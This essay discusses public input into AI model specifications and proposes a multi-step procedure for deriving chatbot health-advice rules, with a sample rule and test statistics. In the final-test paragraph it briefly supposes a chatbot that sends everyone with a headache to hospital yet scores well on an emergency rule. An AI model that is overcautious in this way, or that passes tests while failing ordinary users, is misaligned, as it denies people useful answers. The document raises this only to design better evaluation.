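In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write that decentralised governance has "yet to see real adoption" among mainstream AI developers. Their survey mainly covers blockchains and related technology, but it discusses AI alignment as a possible use of decentralised governance. Whether their judgement also applies to public input depends on what counts as adoption.

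They are right if adoption means that the public has some control. Neither Anthropic's project nor OpenAI's gave participants a binding vote on the rules for a commercial model. OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes to the Spec and that a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final version. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale of public participation, which classes consultation without any obligation to act as "tokenism". OpenAI's exercise belongs in that category, although the label sounds needlessly harsh, since a consultation can still lead to a better rule.

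The claim is too strong if adoption means that public input has affected a commercial product's rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the collective alignment work with several improvements to the Spec in September 2025. The notes on the next three updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, describe changes on mental health, teenagers and other subjects but don't mention that work. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment. OpenAI released the criteria dataset as a research tool, with a statement that the criteria reflect the participants' views rather than its own.

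The latest announcement gives no sign that control is moving to the public. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the limits on how other companies and users can direct the model. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in 2026. Beltoft and colleagues examined how Claude's constitution had developed and concluded that it did not adequately cover important points in their own criteria, which include public participation and a traceable source for each provision.

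Developers could settle much of this argument by marking every line in a specification that came from a public exercise and linking it to the responses behind it. Outsiders could then count the lines and see how many remain after the next rewrite.

### A procedure for health advice from a chatbot

The procedure below combines parts that organisers have tried separately, but nobody has run it as a whole. Its numbers are judgements about what is affordable. It assumes that a British university convenes the exercise and that one developer has agreed to take part. It would probably take about 18 months.

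1. Agree the terms. The university forms a steering group of five patients, four carers and three clinicians. The developer makes its public promises about how it will respond and hands over its current plans in confidence. The output is a published agreement.
2. Collect situations. About 500 people describe a health question that a chatbot answered badly, or one they would worry about asking. Staff collect some of these by phone and in clinics. Two people merge them into about 60 situations and ask 50 contributors whether the summaries are accurate. The output is a long list with the original words attached.
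3. Remove settled questions. A doctor, a pharmacist and a lawyer take out anything that evidence or law already answers, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol. The output is a list of about 45 situations and a public record of what they removed.
4. Rank the rest. The interim survey goes to 1,000 adults who match the population and 500 people who have a long-term illness or care for someone who does. The organisers count the two groups separately, by a rule they have already published. A workshop of 18 patients and carers and nine clinicians then agrees the order. The output is a Top 10.
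5. Find the trade-offs. A new panel of 40 people, drawn at random within each group, meets for four days. For each of the ten situations, they privately judge eight cases with four very different answers. They can reject all the answers and write a better one. They then discuss their reasons and judge the cases again. The output is 80 judged cases, with reasons and dissents.
6. Write the rules. One writer from the university and one from the developer see four of the eight cases for each situation and draft a rule that fits them. Another 200 people then apply the rule to the other four cases. If fewer than 80% of their choices match the panel's, the writers try again, or the panel marks the rule as contested. The output is ten rules with examples and any minority versions.
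7. Train the model. The developer produces training data from the rules and published examples. The university reads 300 of the conversations to check that they include exceptions and different kinds of user. The output is a new version of the model.
8. Test it. Patients, carers and clinicians write 20 new cases for each rule, which the developer doesn't see. Sixty other people score the old and new models' answers without knowing which is which, with three people marking each answer. The output is a public table of results.

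One rule from step 6 might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | Someone with an incurable illness asks whether a treatment will cure them |
| Main version | Tell the truth about a cure, ask how much they want to know, and give survival figures only on request |
| Minority version | Offer the figures unless the person declines, because people need time to plan |
| Hard example | She doesn't want numbers but asks whether to book a holiday for next summer |
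| Limit | Never suggest that a cure is likely when it isn't |
| Side effect to test for | The chatbot asks how much detail people want when they need an urgent answer |

The final test has 200 cases. If the new model passes three quarters of them, its overall score will be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. Each rule's score is based on only 20 cases, so its margin of error is about 19 points, and the organisers should not claim that one rule worked better than another unless the gap is very large. They should also ask both models 100 ordinary health questions unrelated to the rules, because a chatbot that has learned to send everyone with a headache to hospital could still score well on a rule about emergencies.

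The sixth step is the weakest, because many different rules can fit the same few choices. If the panel prefers the gentler answer in all four cases the writers see, it may want gentleness in general, gentleness only for people who are dying, or just short answers. OpenAI likewise warns that there is no exact way to decide whether people's comments on single conversations support a general rule.

The other four cases offer only limited protection against a bad rule. A rule that is wrong in a fifth of real cases has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of being right in all four. With 14 cases, the chance falls to about 4%, but the panel would then have to judge 18 cases for each situation, or 180 in four days, which is too many to consider carefully. An organiser who can't add more days should write rules for only the top five situations and use all 18 cases for each.
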